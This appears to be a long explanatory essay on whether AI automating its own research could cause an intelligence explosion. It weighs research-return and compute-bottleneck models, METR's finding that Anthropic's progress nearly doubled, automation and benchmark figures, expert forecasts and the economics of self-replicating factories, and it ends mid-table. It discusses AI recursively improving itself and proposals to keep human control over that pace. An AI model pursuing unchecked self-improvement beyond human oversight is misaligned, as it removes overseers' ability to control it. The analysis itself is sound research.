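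The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the Noahpinion blog. This is plausible because researchers can find each idea only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI developers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of data. But the increasing difficulty prevents acceleration only if it lowers r to 1 or below.

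### The same r can mean different speeds

The ratio r is easy to confuse with p, the exponent in the growth equation, because both have a threshold of 1. In terms of crowding, m, and the rate at which ideas get harder to find, b, they are

r = m/b

p = 1 + m − b

Both r and p are above 1 exactly when m is greater than b, so either can be used to tell whether growth accelerates. But they usually give different measures of how strongly it accelerates. If m is 0.5 and b is 0.25, for example, r is 2 but p is only 1.25.

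Chan and colleagues use average values of 1.40 for m and 1.01 for b, which make r and p both about 1.39. The two agree here only because b is almost exactly 1. If AI takes over all the research and the first doubling of software takes 4.5 months, each later doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at the original pace takes about five weeks.

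An m of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though researchers usually get in each other's way. Naam criticizes this assumption in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*. Past growth rates give better information about r than about m or b separately, so the table holds r constant and varies m.

| m | b | r | p | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
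|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 1.28 | 23 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 1.14 | 44 months |

With strong crowding, people have more than twice as long to respond at the same r. All three times also depend on r staying constant and nothing else slowing progress, but r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits.

### When researchers outnumber experiments

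AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If a laboratory multiplies its researchers while its stock of chips stays fixed, each researcher can run fewer experiments. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, more careful thought can largely make up for missing experiments, but if it is below 1, additional thought soon adds almost nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

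A standard formula makes this exact. Let L be research labour, E the number of experiments and σ the elasticity of substitution, and suppose that both inputs matter equally at the start. Then

effective research = (½L^q + ½E^q)^(1/q), where q = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × E. The table shows a laboratory's effective research, which starts at 1, as its labour increases and its experiments stay fixed.

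| Elasticity of substitution | Labour rises tenfold | Labour rises a thousandfold | Labour rises without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold increase in labour achieves most of what any increase could. Growth could then accelerate forever only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider this implausible because it would mean that a fixed team of human researchers could have caused an explosion on its own.

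They estimated the elasticity from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so they looked at how far the companies shifted from people to computing power in response. A large shift suggests that computing power can replace researchers. The estimate was 2.58, well above the threshold.

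Their other version counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power. As the largest models grew, an experiment at nearly the same scale needed more computing power, and its cost rose faster than wages. Wages still became a smaller share of spending, so companies probably cannot easily replace experiments with researchers. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

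The first estimate is more relevant if researchers can learn enough from small experiments, and the second if they have to test ideas on something close to the largest model. The data are too weak to settle which is the case. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The frontier version also uses training computing power to explain research computing power, which was itself calculated from training computing power, so its very low elasticity may be partly an artefact.

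The assumed ratio may also be far from the truth. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development computing power for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs, which would mean that research used nine times as much as training, rather than a third as much. A different ratio would leave both elasticities unchanged if it were constant, but a ratio this uncertain may well have changed over ten years.

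### Cheaper experiments and shorter training runs

Forethought replies that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If an improvement let researchers train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, everyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. This is a good reply if the necessary experiments stay the same size. But an algorithm that cuts the computing power for an experiment to a tenth also lets the laboratory train a more powerful model with the same chips. Whitfill and Wu point out that if experiments have to grow along with that model, the laboratory can run no more of them than before.

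Laboratories can also extrapolate from small experiments to large models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Such extrapolation can make each chip far more useful for research, but a one-time gain does not permanently remove the bottleneck. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a thousandfold increase in the number of useful experiments that can be run does not change the condition for an explosion, because labour eventually outgrows that supply too. To keep the bottleneck from returning, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolation. Chan and colleagues think further research could plausibly improve extrapolation, but note that small experiments may reveal little about what works at much larger scales.

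Forethought suggests other ways to save computing power. AI researchers could remove bugs before running an experiment, stop it as soon as the result is clear, or work on scaffolds and other improvements that need little training. These savings could matter a lot at first, but some have a low limit. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that code that already uses a chip at 50 per cent efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

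They also describe how progress could speed up and then stall because AI improves only some parts of the process. Suppose training has two necessary parts, each using half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part a thousand times more efficient almost halves the total computing power needed, but improving it further saves almost nothing more. For a while, the rapid gains in that part could look like the start of an explosion.

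Training time is another obstacle, since the largest training runs can take three months or more. Forethought replies that a laboratory can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. With a 30-fold gain, for instance, it could train a model in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective computing power. But the part of the gain used to shorten training can't also be used to make the model more capable. Forethought also suggests that the length of training runs could eventually approach zero, which seems optimistic given Ord's argument that generation times will probably reach a minimum.

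Training runs of a few weeks would still allow very rapid progress, and developers can improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch. So the need for training is a better reason to expect delays than to rule out an explosion. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how far such workarounds can go.

### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

Naam thinks AI will improve extremely fast compared with almost any other technology, but without an intelligence explosion. In a September 2026 post, Naam estimated that the self-improvement loop would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. This puts the current loop gain, which must exceed 1 for an explosion, at about 0.1 to 0.2.

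Cunningham and colleagues also find the loop too weak, but by much less. They multiply three quantities:

- the return to research, r, which they put at about 1;
- the increase in research effort from a one-point rise in AI capability;
- the rise in capability from better algorithms.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. A 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises capability by about 0.065 points, so the loop sustains itself if each point raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They estimate that the current figure is around 9 per cent, based on engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, which makes the loop gain about 0.6. They describe the calculation as very rough, and say the effect has been getting stronger.

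Most of the gap between 0.6 and Naam's range could come from how one measures AI's contribution to research. Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reports, but also suggest calculating the contribution from spending. If a company divides its budget efficiently, the share it spends on running AI for research indicates how much that AI contributes. They combine this share with an estimate of how many extra copies of a model are worth as much as a more capable one. With their values, the loop gain is roughly one to two times the share. If the share is 10 per cent, the loop gain is 0.1 to 0.2 and the loop is five to ten times too weak, the same range as Naam's.

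No laboratory publishes this share, so 10 per cent is only an illustration. Raising it to 30 per cent would triple the loop gain, even if ideas remained just as hard to find. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the portion of its research computing power used to run coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months, so the share may already be rising fast.

Naam also bases his scepticism on data from OpenAI, where the number of tokens (pieces of text that models process) per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. On average, each 1 per cent increase in tokens accompanied an increase of about 0.1 per cent in experiments. If research output rose no faster than experiments, and everything else in the loop were proportional, the loop gain would be about 0.1. But the number of experiments may be a poor measure of output. AI could help researchers choose better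 experiments without running many more, and a shortage of chips could limit how many they run, however good the AI is.

Naam's estimate seems reasonable for the present loop, in which people still do much of the work. Step 3a concerns what happens once machines can replace them. If a fully automated laboratory spent half its budget on running AI researchers and half on experiments, the same formula would give a loop gain of about 0.5 to 1 with an r of 1, which is still not enough for an intelligence explosion. With an r of 2, the gain would be about 1 to 2. Naam is right that automation does not remove diminishing returns, but it could remove much of the gap he measures.

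In a separate argument about large teams of AI agents, Naam reviews experiments in which adding agents helped solve many problems faster but did much less to help solve harder ones. The gains often grew only with the logarithm of the number of agents, or more slowly, so each tenfold increase brought the same small improvement or less. Growth can also be slow under a power law. For example, if output grows as the 0.1 power of the number of agents, doubling output takes 1,024 times as many agents. Naam concludes that with logarithmic returns, the growing number of AI researchers could not keep up with the growing difficulty of research.

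This would be a serious problem if it applied to research as a whole. But human researchers also get in each other's way, and the historical estimates of r already include that effect. Naam's objection lowers those estimates only if AI copies duplicate each other's work more than people do. They may, because they share the same blind spots. However, about 10,000 agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. Naam fairly replies that the number of agents does not show how much each additional one contributed, but the result does show that a large team can solve at least one extremely hard problem.

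In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill discussed possible bottlenecks in data, computing power for training and experiments, and abilities that help with only some kinds of research. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of these, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Judging whether a system has improved

Even with plenty of researchers and chips, a system needs a way to identify which changes are improvements. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, consider a model that trains a successor on its own output. The successor is no better than the original if it reproduces that output perfectly, and different but not necessarily better if it makes errors. Over several generations, the models may lose rare information and exaggerate earlier errors, which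 researchers call model collapse.

Outside data can correct the errors. In a simple version of Zenil and colleagues' model, if 10 per cent of each generation's training data comes from outside, each generation removes 10 per cent of the remaining error, and about a tenth is left after 22 generations. The outside share can shrink towards zero if it does so slowly enough. If it falls from a half to a third, a quarter and so on, the error still disappears in the long run. If it starts at a half and halves each generation, about 29 per cent of the original error never goes away. Zenil and colleagues therefore reject as too strong the claim that the outside share must always stay above some fixed minimum.

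Correcting errors in this way only brings a model closer to the outside data. To go beyond the data, the model needs a reliable test of whether a new answer or design is better. If the same model proposes a change, sets the goal and judges the result, a rising score may only mean that its proposals fit its own judgments more closely. The test does not have to involve people, since an AI that runs its own laboratory could still learn from a failed experiment that it was wrong.

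This argument is strong against the idea that a model could become ever more intelligent just by thinking about its own output, but much weaker where a computer can check the answers. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that in mathematics, a model can generate many problems, keep the solutions that pass a check and use them to train its successor. Finding a solution is often much harder than checking it, so the successor can learn to solve problems that the original usually could not. Zenil and colleagues accept that proof checkers, experiments and measured performance can provide the outside test.

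AI research has many tests of this kind, such as whether a new algorithm trains a model with less computing power or whether new code runs faster. According to the Noahpinion post, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research is enough like mathematics that AI could make equally sudden progress in it. If he is right, the need for an outside judge will not stop the loop in AI research.

A feedback loop in which AI helps to improve its own algorithms might still not improve AI in general. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The loop depends only on the narrow abilities, so these could accelerate while the broad ones do not. Naam similarly expects AI to become superhuman in fields where answers are easy to check. Hanson, in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, doubts that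 large gains in mathematics and coding would carry over to most other jobs.

Whether they do depends partly on how quickly AI can get feedback in those jobs. Chan and colleagues give biology as an example of a field where progress may depend on slow, unreliable or expensive real-world tests. An AI that had become vastly better at writing algorithms might still have to wait months for laboratory results to find out whether it had become better at designing drugs.

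## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is already speeding up AI research at one leading company, at least. METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measurements, examined internal data at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Infobae, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. But people still direct the research there, while step 3a concerns what happens once machines can do all of it.

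### Three measures that are easy to confuse

Claims about AI research usually refer to one of three things: the share of the work that AI does, how much faster researchers work with AI, or how much faster AI itself improves. AI's share of the work can be close to 100 per cent while AI improves only modestly faster. Suppose a project takes 20 working days, and AI then takes over all the coding. The researcher needs only a day to give instructions and check the code.

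| Part of the project | Days without AI | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 8 | 1 |
| Choosing experiments and interpreting results | 6 | 6 |
| Waiting for experiments to run | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 20 | 13 |

AI now writes 100 per cent of the code. The researcher's own work has fallen from 14 days to seven, so the researcher is twice as fast. The project as a whole is only about 1.5 times as fast, because the experiments take as long as before. If half of AI's progress comes from research like this and half from growth in computing power, which continues at its old pace, AI improves only about 1.3 times as fast. (The researcher could start a second project while waiting, but its experiments would need chips too.)

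Human work can hold up AI in the same way. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that a research process can run only as fast as its slowest stage. They cite Anthropic's report that sessions with its model Claude spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. If people replied instantly, each session would finish in about a fifth of the time. The whole company would not necessarily work five times faster, because an idle session costs little and staff may open more of them than they can attend to.

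### The share of the work

At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026, according to Chan and colleagues. By November it was over 90 per cent. Anthropic also rates its research and development work on a scale from zero (no AI involvement) to five (full autonomy). At level three, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, while people make the decisions and put the parts together. At level four, AI leads and people supervise only at a high level.

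In August 2026 more than 90 per cent of the work was at level three or above, but AI led only 26 per cent of it, up from about 1 per cent early in the year. AI was not fully autonomous in any category of work that Anthropic measured. These figures all describe the same company at about the same time, so someone could make AI research sound almost automated or hardly automated by choosing which one to cite.

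The averages can also hide differences between lines of research. Pistillo and colleagues note that people might remain involved in most research while AI leads every task in one line of it. A feedback loop could then start there, well before it showed in the company's overall figures. They recommend that companies report the level of automation for each type of task and identify any line of research that AI leads from beginning to end.

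In November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI agents' effort for every human workday. This figure measures only effort, so a day an agent spends on a hopeless approach counts as much as a day it spends solving a problem. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take staff days. But GPT-6 Astra failed some of the company's debugging tasks that experienced researchers could complete in hours or days.

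### The speed of researchers

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR considered these estimates very weak evidence because employees had given them little thought and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

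People can also be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. In a 2025 METR trial, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced software developers completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with AI. The AI tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the trial is a poor guide to how much AI helps now, but it is still a good reason to distrust self-reported gains.

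Even an accurate estimate of speed can exaggerate the benefit of AI. Suppose AI takes ten minutes to build a chart that would have taken a researcher two hours. The work was done 12 times as fast, but the researcher might never have bothered to make the chart without AI. METR (2026) therefore surveyed people about the value of their work as well as its speed. Comparing times can also understate the benefit if AI allows people to do more valuable work.

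Another approach is to estimate the speedup from the amount of code produced. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If every project still needed the same amount of code, this would mean eight times as many projects, but researchers probably use more code per project now that it is easier to produce. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded from standard economic models that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Kwa assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, and some of his colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

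### The speed of AI progress

METR's investigation at Anthropic comes closest to measuring the speed of progress directly. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate was also about two, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

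METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. On that estimate, the use of AI would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast even without the other causes. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant, and that AI working alone contributed much less. METR saw signs that this would soon change.

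The estimate could be too high for two reasons. The index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI tends to improve fastest on such tasks. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. Like other claims about rates of improvement, the estimate also depends on the scale used.

Outsiders had seen less evidence of acceleration. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, reported that Anthropic's benchmark results showed faster growth after the release of its Mythos models, but that Epoch AI's independent results showed no recent speed-up as of August. One reason may be that the companies' best models are not public. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos,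 and that the underlying rate did not change. This argument fails once the unreleased models that METR examined are included.

The result surprised many people who follow AI closely. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected progress to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

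METR's finding also bears on an earlier dispute about how much more productive researchers must become for progress to double. Anthropic had estimated that this would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as a gain of about 40-fold and argues that fivefold would be enough. Another model, from the AI Futures Project, estimates about eightfold. If METR is right that progress has nearly doubled and that AI is the main cause, Anthropic's estimate looks far too high, because even the employees' generous guess at their productivity gain was only 12-fold.

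Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to know by exactly how much.

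### Engineering and invention

The company figures describe people and AI working together. Tests in which AI works alone give a better idea of how close it is to replacing researchers. Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, collected many such tests, including these:

| Test | Task | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | Reproduce the results of a research paper from its code | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
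| MLE-Bench | Compete in 75 machine learning competitions | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| Anthropic's training task | Make a small language model train faster | 2.9 times as fast (May 2025) | 52 times as fast (April 2026) |

On the last of the three tests, a person would need four to eight hours to make training four times as fast. In all three, the AI has a clear goal and a way to tell whether it has succeeded, and most of the work is engineering.

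In PostTrainBench, a harder test, an AI agent has to take a small language model that has had only its main training and train it further to raise its score on a benchmark. This further training is a normal part of building a modern AI system. The human standard is the version released by the model's developer, which is demanding because experienced researchers worked on it. In April 2026 the best agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored 25 to 28 per cent on average, about half the 51 per cent scored by the human versions.

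AI has sometimes beaten people at research. In an Anthropic project on an open problem in AI safety, agents proposed and tested their own hypotheses. IFP reports that they improved performance by 97 per cent, while two human researchers improved it by 23 per cent in a similar amount of time, five to seven days. However, a person had given the agents a research direction, and Clark notes that the work was small in scale and that the methods did not yet carry over to a model in commercial use.

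AI seems weaker at finding major new ideas for building models. In the post that ETV Bharat reproduced, McCandlish reported METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. In May 2026, Clark thought that AI could not yet invent anything as radical as the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

AI can already carry out some research projects from beginning to end. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine learning conference. They call this an early proof of concept. One accepted paper does not show how often such a system succeeds. In some situations, they add, AI is better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work.

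AI's difficulty with major new ideas is evidence that it has not yet matched researchers in general. It is weaker evidence about how long that will take, because AI also did badly on CORE-Bench in 2024 and had almost solved it 15 months later. Inventing a good method may be different, because an agent can check many small engineering steps within seconds but may need a long series of expensive experiments to learn whether an idea was worth pursuing.

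### What researchers and company staff expect

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks there is at least a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement. He argues that AI research is mostly making systems larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that AI is already good at most of this. He thinks AI could keep improving itself even without radically new ideas, though more slowly.

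Clark's forecast is therefore mainly about step two. Someone could agree that AI will take over the research by 2028 and still expect progress to continue at about its present pace. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 report from his company, Anthropic, is more cautious about the timing. It says that this kind of self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

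In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The letter claimed that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that being able to control the pace is a good way to reduce those risks. It gave no specific evidence for any of these claims.

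IFP examined the claims separately. It found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, though much less is known about how far automation would speed up AI. It considered the other two claims plausible but hard to measure, because they depend more on qualitative arguments. It contrasted the companies' statements, which suggest full automation by 2028, with a simple METR model in which AI can do over 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. IFP also said that full automation might only allow AI to keep improving at its current rate.

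The September 2026 white paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors from companies, universities and research groups. They include Hinton, Bengio, Clark, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, and Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, whose estimates of the returns to software research appear earlier. The group thinks AI is on track to automate most AI research, and possibly all of it, within a few years. They conclude from preliminary and partly mixed evidence that this could set off an intelligence explosion, but that productivity gains are not yet large enough to do so.

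One argument that more or faster researchers should speed up AI progress is that losing researchers would probably slow it a great deal. This would be true if AI companies had only a tenth as many researchers, or if the researchers worked at a tenth of their speed. That is a good reason to think that researchers matter, but adding them could have a smaller effect than losing them. A restaurant that lost nine of its ten cooks would serve far fewer meals, but putting a hundred cooks in the same kitchen would not let it serve ten times as many as before.

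Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at a leading AI company, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to progress from coding assistant to independent researcher, but they disagreed about what would follow, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth.

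The interviews are better for learning people's reasons than for estimating how common their views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only about 14 per cent took part. They found some invitees by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement and others through personal contacts, which probably favoured people who already took the idea seriously.

People at AI companies may have financial reasons to exaggerate. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion*, from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, advises caution about insiders' predictions because companies benefit from hype. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR to examine its data, and investors may like to hear that a company's AI is speeding up its own development. METR does not accept payment for such work, but AI companies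 give it free use of their models (Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

These incentives are a reason to check the claims, but they do not fully explain them. Asking governments to control the pace of one's own industry is an unlikely sales tactic, and Hinton and Bengio, who work at universities, give similar warnings. Company staff also see unreleased models and internal data that academics do not. The difference between the two groups in the interviews could come from better information, financial interest, or self-selection, since people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to work on it.

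### Does the lack of an explosion count against step 3a?

AI writes almost all the code at a leading laboratory, and no explosion has followed, so automating the coding was not enough to cause one. But step 3a applies once machines match humans at AI research, which they have not yet done. People still choose the direction of the research and make the important decisions, and according to METR, AI still depends on them for the most important contributions.

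The lack of an explosion is therefore only weak evidence against step 3a. Suppose someone gives step 3a a 50 per cent chance of being true. They think that if it is true, there was a 10 per cent chance that the present level of automation would already have started an explosion, and that if it is false, there was no chance. Seeing no explosion should then lower their probability for step 3a from 50 per cent to about 47 per cent. Only someone who had expected partial automation to start an explosion should change their mind much.

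AI could, however, speed up research substantially before taking over all of it. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report partly for overlooking this possibility, and METR's later finding suggests that it has now happened. If better AI has nearly doubled the rate of progress while leading only about a quarter of the work, then the first half of the feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up research, already exists.

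But one doubling does not show that the process can sustain itself. A laboratory that adopts a useful tool may work twice as fast without speeding up any further, just as accountants did not keep getting faster after they adopted spreadsheets. An explosion requires the faster research to produce AI that speeds up research again, by enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. As of mid-2026, estimates by Naam and by Cunningham and colleagues both put the loop's strength below that level.

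The two sides differ more clearly about what will happen next.

| Development | Prediction if step 3a is true | Prediction if step 3a is false |
|---|---|---|
| AI leads more and more of the research | Progress speeds up, with the largest gains as the last human tasks disappear | Progress speeds up for a while, then settles at a new rate |
| AI takes over all of the research | Progress keeps getting faster, even with the same chips | AI mainly makes up for the growing difficulty of research |
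| Experiments become the slowest part | AI finds ways to learn more from smaller experiments | The supply of chips sets the pace |

At a July 2025 CSET workshop for experts from companies, government, universities and civil society, participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that would level off much earlier. Participants broadly agreed that something like an intelligence explosion was possible and worth preparing for. But CSET warned that new data might not settle the disagreement between the two groups, because they made different assumptions about how AI research works.

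The 20-day project shows why. If AI also did the remaining human work instantly, only the six days of waiting for experiments would be left, making the project about 3.3 times as fast as without AI. A sceptic would see those six days as a limit, while someone who expects an intelligence explosion would reply that a better researcher would need fewer or shorter experiments. We can't tell which of them is right from data on the present stage, in which the project takes 13 days.

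Even large changes could leave both sides unconvinced. Suppose AI leads 80 per cent of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027 and progress is still only twice as fast as before. People who accept step 3a could say that the remaining 20 per cent is limiting the overall pace. If progress is four times as fast instead, sceptics could say that AI has automated the easy parts and that the gains will soon run out. Both replies are reasonable, but anyone who could explain away every result like this is no longer making a prediction. Each side could make its view easier to test by saying in advance how fast it expects progress to be at a given level of automation.

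Better data from the companies would narrow the disagreement. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. Those figures would make it easier to estimate whether the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself. Without them, outsiders might learn of an acceleration late. Half of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected companies to keep research-capable AI for their own use, and CSET's participants thought AI research could accelerate enormously in secret.

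The clearest test would be a laboratory that had automated all of its research and kept a fixed stock of chips. If its models then improved at an ordinary pace for several years, that would be strong evidence against step 3a, at least for software. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so such a test could begin within a few years if the companies' forecasts are right. But no company is likely to stop buying chips, so it will be hard to tell how much of any acceleration comes from AI and how much from new hardware.

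## Would a rapid rise in machine intelligence transform the world?

A rapid rise in machine intelligence would probably transform the world, but the change could take decades instead of years. Step 3b, the claim that radical change would follow soon, needs its own argument because intelligence changes little until someone puts it to use. If a machine designed a much better battery in one second, somebody would still have to test the battery, build a factory to make it and persuade carmakers to buy it.

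### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse give one of the most detailed arguments for step 3b in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. In their account, AI becomes able to do vastly more research, which causes a technology explosion, a large and lasting increase in the speed of technological progress. New technology, especially in robotics, then causes an industrial explosion, in which machines build factories that make more machines.

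By one estimate, fitting a century of technological progress, at the usual rate, into ten years would take a little over 600 times the present research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, and technology (measured by how much an economy produces from the same labour and capital) improves by about 1.25 per cent. The estimate uses a version of Jones's research equation, in which doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 68 per cent. To make progress ten times as fast, research effort first has to jump to about 21.5 times its present level. It then has to grow by 40 per cent a year instead of 4, because ideas get harder to find ten times as quickly. Over a decade, that growth multiplies research effort by another 29, which gives the total of a little over 600 (21.5 × 29).

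In the paper's conservative scenario, once AI matches human researchers, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in ten years. (A later passage gives ten billion, which doesn't fit that growth rate.) By the paper's calculation, this growth would bring more than 300 years of progress in a decade.

Research also needs laboratories, equipment and people to run experiments. To allow for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement from roughly 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, which still leaves a large margin. But their adjustment assumes that enough extra thinking can always make up for missing equipment. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, then with their weight of 70 per cent for thinking and a fixed stock of equipment, even unlimited thinking would make technological progress only about two and a half times as fast.

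They also consider a formula in which progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort, because some experiments have to wait for others. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then makes progress about 13 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede in a footnote that, with this formula, the case is no longer clear.

The main reply is that a few fields could supply most of the progress. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology might advance so fast that the average would be high even if medicine made no progress. That may be true, but a century of progress made mostly in mathematics would change daily life much less than the century that brought antibiotics and jet aircraft. A stronger reply is that if equipment were the bottleneck, AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of work choosing the best experiments, and people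 would have strong reason to build more laboratories. The speed of progress would then depend partly on how fast people could build them.

History is also compatible with a more pessimistic view. The number of researchers has risen about 20-fold since 1930, while technology has improved at a roughly constant rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse attribute this to ideas getting harder to find, and their 600-fold figure already accounts for it. But Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* emphasises barriers to putting ideas into practice. If those barriers explain much of why progress has not sped up, a large increase in AI research would mostly produce ideas that go unused.

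### Factories that build factories

In the past, more machines always needed more people to run them, so the stock of machines could not grow explosively. Robots that could do almost all skilled manual work would remove this limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how quickly such robots could pay for themselves. A robot that works day and night might work five times as many hours as an employee who earns $50,000 a year, so its work would be worth $250,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to buy and $25,000 a year to run, it would pay for itself in less than six months, and its owner could then buy another.

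This estimate is a better guide to the start of the process than to its later stages. As robots multiply, the price of the work they do will fall, and each new robot will take longer to pay for itself. Construction time also limits growth, since power stations and advanced factories typically take one to three years to build. If automated factories could copy themselves in two years and used three quarters of their capacity to do so, their number would double about every two and a half years. MacAskill and Moorhouse think much faster doubling is eventually possible, since a population of fruit flies can double its total mass in less than a week.

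Energy would not stop this growth soon. Humanity's energy use is about 0.01 per cent of the solar energy that reaches the Earth, so a hundredfold increase would bring it to only 1 per cent. The more immediate obstacle is that robots are clumsy. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person, though they expected rapid improvement.

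### Three feedback loops

Factories also matter for step 3a, because some make the chips that AI runs on. Forethought has estimated how long each of its three feedback loops takes to complete one cycle and how likely each is to produce accelerating progress by itself.

| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates alone | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
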